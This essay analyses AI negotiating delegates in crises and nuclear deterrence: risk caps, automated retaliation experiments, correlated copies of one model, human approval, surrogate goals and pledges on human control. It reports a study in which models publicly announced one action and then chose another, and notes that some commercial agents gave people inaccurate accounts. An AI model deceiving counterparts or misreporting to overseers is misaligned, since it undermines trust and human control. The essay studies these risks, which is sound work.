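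### Softening only towards dangers nobody chose

A more selective delegate could apply the cap only to dangers that the opponent did not create. For example, it would give way when two fleets are manoeuvring in fog, but hold firm if the other fleet had entered the fog on purpose. An opponent would then gain nothing by raising L.

The delegate would have to distinguish danger that one side creates deliberately from danger that it doesn't intend, and brinkmanship mixes the two by design. In October 1962 Kennedy's blockade was deliberate, but Moscow had not approved shooting down the American plane over Cuba. A delegate reading the reports would have had to decide during the crisis who had made it dangerous.

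Mistakes about whether the opponent manufactured the danger would cause large expected losses. Suppose L is 1,000,000 and the delegate accepts a 10% risk of breakdown whenever it thinks the opponent manufactured the danger. If it makes that judgment wrongly in 5% of accidental cases, its expected loss across those cases is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 5,000, fifty times the cap. To stay within the cap, it could make that mistake in at most one in a thousand accidental cases.

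Holding firm also risks heavy losses when the delegate is right that a threat was manufactured, because a war does the same damage whoever caused the danger. If the prize is 600, giving in to a manufactured threat loses 600, while holding firm loses about 100,000 on average. Firmness is therefore worthwhile only if it deters all but fewer than one in every 167 would-be threateners. To be deterred, opponents would have to know the policy in advance and believe it.

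### Automatic retaliation

Nuclear deterrence seems to need that kind of belief. An attacker may doubt a government's promise to retaliate for a nuclear attack, because retaliation would come too late to save the government. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to strengthen its deterrent. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, explain that once someone had activated Perimeter, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one but found no working link to the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a protected bunker. Three officers there would launch small rockets that flew across the country and triggered the launch of the remaining missiles (*Strangelove redux*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). Some form of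 the system may still be active.

By this description, Perimeter could not have launched anything over a territorial dispute, or on a false warning alone. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was false and did not pass it to his superiors. A machine set to launch on such a warning would have started a nuclear war.

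Schwartz and Horowitz tested a much more aggressive use of automation. They asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin controlled the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected such an attack. The researchers then compared the answers:

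| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% either way) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | Lower, but possibly by chance | 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

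The Members of Parliament were less willing to attack, even though they did not think a nuclear response was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The sample was small, so the difference between politicians and the public may not be real.

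These results give some support to the view that automated firmness works, but respondents learned in the scenario that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to convince its opponent of that, and the opponent would have good reason to suspect a bluff.

The experiments also show how dangerous the tactic would be. In the first, between 42% and 47% of people still supported attacking. Suppose, crudely, that automation lowers the chance of a NATO attack from 47% to 42%. The machine would then launch in 42% of such crises. If Putin kept control and launched after 39% of attacks, as the Members of Parliament expected, he would use nuclear weapons in about 18% of crises. Automation would make these crises safer only if he would otherwise launch after more than about 89% of attacks.

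A government can keep its deterrent without giving a firm negotiator control of it. The cap could apply to the delegate that bargains, while people decide how to answer a nuclear attack. An opponent that won a concession from the delegate would still face retaliation if it attacked. The government would give up some ability to win other disputes with nuclear threats, but that ability may not be worth much. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a study by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence.

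### Giving in may invite another demand

In the autumn of 1939 Stalin wanted Finnish territory to protect Leningrad from a German attack. His demands included a naval base at Hanko, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border. Sechser describes Soviet negotiators pointing at a map and repeatedly asking the Finns whether they might give up one island or another. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, in which perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died, Finland gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded. Sechser thinks both sides held out for too much.

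On these facts alone, Finland should have been less firm. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940. Finland lost territory and thousands of lives but stayed independent. The Finns worried that Stalin would not stop at the islands. Nobody can know whether he would have, but a delegate that weighed only the islands against the losses from a war would have missed that risk.

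The same worry drives Hwang's model of budget fights, and Sechser's model with two disputes shows how it lowers the most a sensible negotiator will concede when the alternative is war. Suppose, as before, that the prize is worth 100 and the coercer has a 30% chance of winning it in a war. War would cost a weak target 30, a tough one 10 and the coercer 20. The coercer doesn't know which kind of target it faces. In a single dispute, the weak target would accept a demand of up to 60 and the tough one up to 40. Now add a later dispute that counts half as much as the present one. If the weak target accepts a demand that a tough one would refuse, the coercer learns that the target is weak and later demands 60 instead of 40. Losing that extra 20 later is as bad as losing 10 now, so the weak target will accept a present demand of no more than 50.

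The coercer demands 50 if it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that the target is tough. Otherwise it demands 40, which both tough and weaker targets accept. If war becomes twice as costly for everyone, the riskier demand rises from 50 to 70 because the target fears war more. The 40% threshold stays the same, so the coercer is just as willing to risk war.

However, accepting a demand that both kinds of target would accept doesn't show which kind the target is, so a delegate can give way on modest demands without looking weak. Sechser also finds that a coercer does better if it can promise not to come back for more. In *Goliath's Curse*, he argues that smaller demands or side payments can make up for the damage that yielding does to a target's reputation. A delegate could ask for such compensation, like the promise not to invade Cuba that Kennedy gave Khrushchev.

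L and the prize should include future effects. If the principal expects a concession to cost 600 now and 5,000 in later demands, holding firm is worth 5,600. Including the later demands changes the critical risk, but it doesn't change a fixed cap when L is very large. With the cap, avoiding a catastrophe takes priority over reputation, which seems right for nuclear war and often wrong for a supply contract.

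### When the prize grows with the cost

The last row of the first table is the cap's worst case. Breakdown would cost 1,000,000, but accepting the other side's terms would cost 900,000, so L is only 100,000. Critical risk is 90%, yet under the cap the delegate gives in at any risk above 0.1%. A country facing a demand that would end its independence could be in this position. In Chicken too, equilibrium firmness depends on V/L and stays the same if the prize and the damage grow in proportion.

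A principal could let B grow with the prize, for instance by setting it at one-sixth of the prize. B would still be 100 for a prize of 600, and for a prize of 900,000 it would be 150,000, which is more than L, so only critical risk would limit the delegate. But leaders in a crisis tend to describe every prize as vital, as some of the briefings in Payne's simulated wars did, and a delegate that believed them would have an excuse to ignore the danger. If B depends on the prize, the principal should decide before any dispute which few interests justify a higher limit. Those higher limits will permit some very large expected losses, because no rule can make it safe to defend something vital against an opponent who also considers it vital.

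### Two copies of one delegate

Both sides may also use the same AI model, which may lead their delegates to make the same choices. Suppose each delegate is firm in 1% of disputes, and breakdown happens only when both are firm. If they choose independently, both are firm in one dispute in 10,000, so with L at 1,000,000 the expected loss to each side is 100, exactly at the cap. If their choices always match, both are firm in one dispute in 100, and the expected loss is 10,000.

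Perfect matching is unlikely, because Jensen and colleagues found that models often give different answers when asked the same question again, and the two delegates would have different instructions. But even with a correlation of just 0.1 between their choices, both would be firm in about one dispute in 920, and the expected loss would be eleven times the cap. A tester who measured each delegate separately would see a firmness of 1% in every case and would have to run the model against itself to find the problem.

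If two delegates always act alike, firmness never wins anything, because whenever one is firm, the other is too. A developer who supplies both should set their firmness to zero or give them a fair way to act differently, such as a public coin toss to decide which one yields. With the coin toss, each principal wins half the time and nobody crashes. The arrangement is fragile, because a principal who switches to a firmer model can win every time against one that yields whenever it loses the toss.

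### Human approval and smaller steps

The simplest alternative to a rigid or submissive delegate is one that needs human approval when the possible loss exceeds a set limit. In a crisis the dangerous step is refusing a deal, so a person should approve refusals as well as agreements. The limit should apply to the total possible loss across the dispute, or an opponent could lead the delegate into disaster through a series of small refusals.

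Asking a person to decide works only if there is time to ask and the person gets an honest account, which the commercial agents that Pan and colleagues tested did not always give. People may also approve whatever the machine recommends. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) warns of this tendency, called automation bias, and of commanders under pressure choosing from options written by an algorithm. If those options omit a workable compromise, a person can be as inflexible as an AI delegate. People can also be too firm without AI advice, as in July 1914.

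A delegate can also respond to a refusal with a small, reversible penalty instead of ending the talks. If suspending one shipment could lead to a loss of 1,000, the cap allows a 10% risk of that loss. But each small step must have very little chance of leading to a large loss. If ten steps each carry a 0.01% chance of a war that would cause a loss of 1,000,000, their combined expected loss is about 1,000, ten times the cap. Kimball proposes that nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI actions that lead towards nuclear escalation.

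### Giving threats a harmless target

*Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) proposes that a principal give its delegate an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, so that opponents will threaten something harmless. Suppose a criminal can destroy a company's records, worth 1,000, and demands 100 to leave them alone. The company makes its delegate care as much about a worthless file as it does about the records. The criminal can now threaten the file instead, and the delegate will pay as often as it would have to save the records. If talks fail 5% of the time and the criminal then carries out the threat, the company's expected loss from the destruction falls from 50 to zero.

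The criminal must believe that the delegate cares about the file, and must find threatening it at least as profitable as threatening the records. The delegate could give him a reason to switch by paying 101 for the file and 100 for the records. The company also has to let the delegate pay. If the criminal expects managers to step in and say that the file is worthless, he will go back to threatening the records. More criminals may try this kind of extortion if destroying a worthless file is easier or carries a lighter sentence.

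Surrogate goals are less useful against brinkmanship, where the danger is a war that starts by accident. A state making a threat may agree to threaten a different target, but an accidental war will destroy real cities whatever the delegates care about.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study a more general version of this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. They call it safe if this is true however the delegates would have played. The principals change their delegates' instructions together, and they don't have to agree on who should win or predict who will.

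For example, two governments send delegates to negotiate over a fishing ground. Each delegate either offers to share the ground or claims all of it. If both claim it, the two navies clash. The governments agree beforehand that in this case they will close the ground for a season instead:

| Delegates' choices | Value to the two governments before the change | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
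| Both offer to share | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| One claims, the other offers to share | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Both claim | −100 and −100 | −2 and −2 |

Making breakdown less harmful can leave both sides worse off if it also makes their delegates firmer. The change leaves neither government worse off in any row, but it is safe only if the delegates keep acting as though each government would lose 100 from a double claim. In the mixed equilibrium of the original game, each delegate claims the ground 4.8% of the time and each government averages 4.76. If the delegates treat the closure as they would have treated a clash, they still claim 4.8% of the time, and the average rises to 4.98. If they notice that each government loses only 2 from a closure, they claim 71% of the time and the average falls to 1.43.

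Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have to assume that delegates play the changed game exactly as they would have played the original. The governments in the example must also be able to check each other's instructions. If one secretly told its delegate to claim the ground every time, it would average about 9.4 against a delegate that still feared a clash. Before the change, the same trick would have earned it no more than playing fair. The method also requires both governments to keep their navies in port if both delegates claim the ground, and to promise this convincingly.

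Dafoe and colleagues warn that some capabilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those used for coercion. A delegate that can prove it will honour a closure can probably also prove it will carry out a threat.

### Models disagree about what a promise means

Arrangements like this one also fail if the delegates attach different meanings to a promise. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five, over ten rounds of six games. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match its announcement.

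The differences were largest in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each is tempted to order the expensive meal, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. When the others announced that they would order the cheap meal, Llama tended to do so too. GPT-5.2 and Claude announced the cheap meal at first but ordered the expensive one. A single Llama among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, compared with 2.62. Llama earned even less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

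Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. That seems only half right, because in all-Llama groups, the agents broke their own announcements in 98% of cases. Llama may treat other models' announcements as commitments, but not its own. By the fourth round, GPT-5.2 and Claude had learned to understand each other, and both were truthfully announcing the expensive meal.

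None of the six games was Chicken. The closest was a game in which a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go, and its gaps in payoff were small. Still, a similar mismatch could be worse in a crisis than in a restaurant. If one delegate announces that it cannot back down and the other assumes it is bluffing, neither will yield. GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its announcements in one game and 97% in another, so a model's good record in trade talks is weak evidence of how it would behave in a military standoff. Delegates that need to rely on each other's promises should back them with some guarantee, such as a deposit held by a third party.

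### What governments have promised

Governments have so far committed only to the principle that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control, and that Russia has not. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, jointly endorsed the principle, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. An American defence law for 2025 says that AI must not compromise the principle of keeping a person involved in the use of nuclear weapons. Two Democrats in Congress cited the law in September 2026 when they asked President Trump to get the same commitment from Xi, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control*.

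Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His remarks covered more than nuclear weapons but did not mention them by name. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

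A binding agreement among all the nuclear powers looks distant. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* claims that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Even so, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements about AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons.

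Kimball calls human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definition of it and no way to hold each other to it. The definition matters for a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, in which three officers had to act before any missile flew. The Soviet Union could truthfully have said that people made the final decision, even though the system existed to make sure the officers launched. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has urged the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they don't use the same words for different degrees of automation.

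The promises also apply very late in a dispute. A government could keep a person in charge of every launch and still let an AI delegate refuse compromises for weeks, until that person had only minutes left to decide. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and to allow independent audits. If the audits also covered negotiation, auditors could check how firm a delegate is and what it does as the danger rises.
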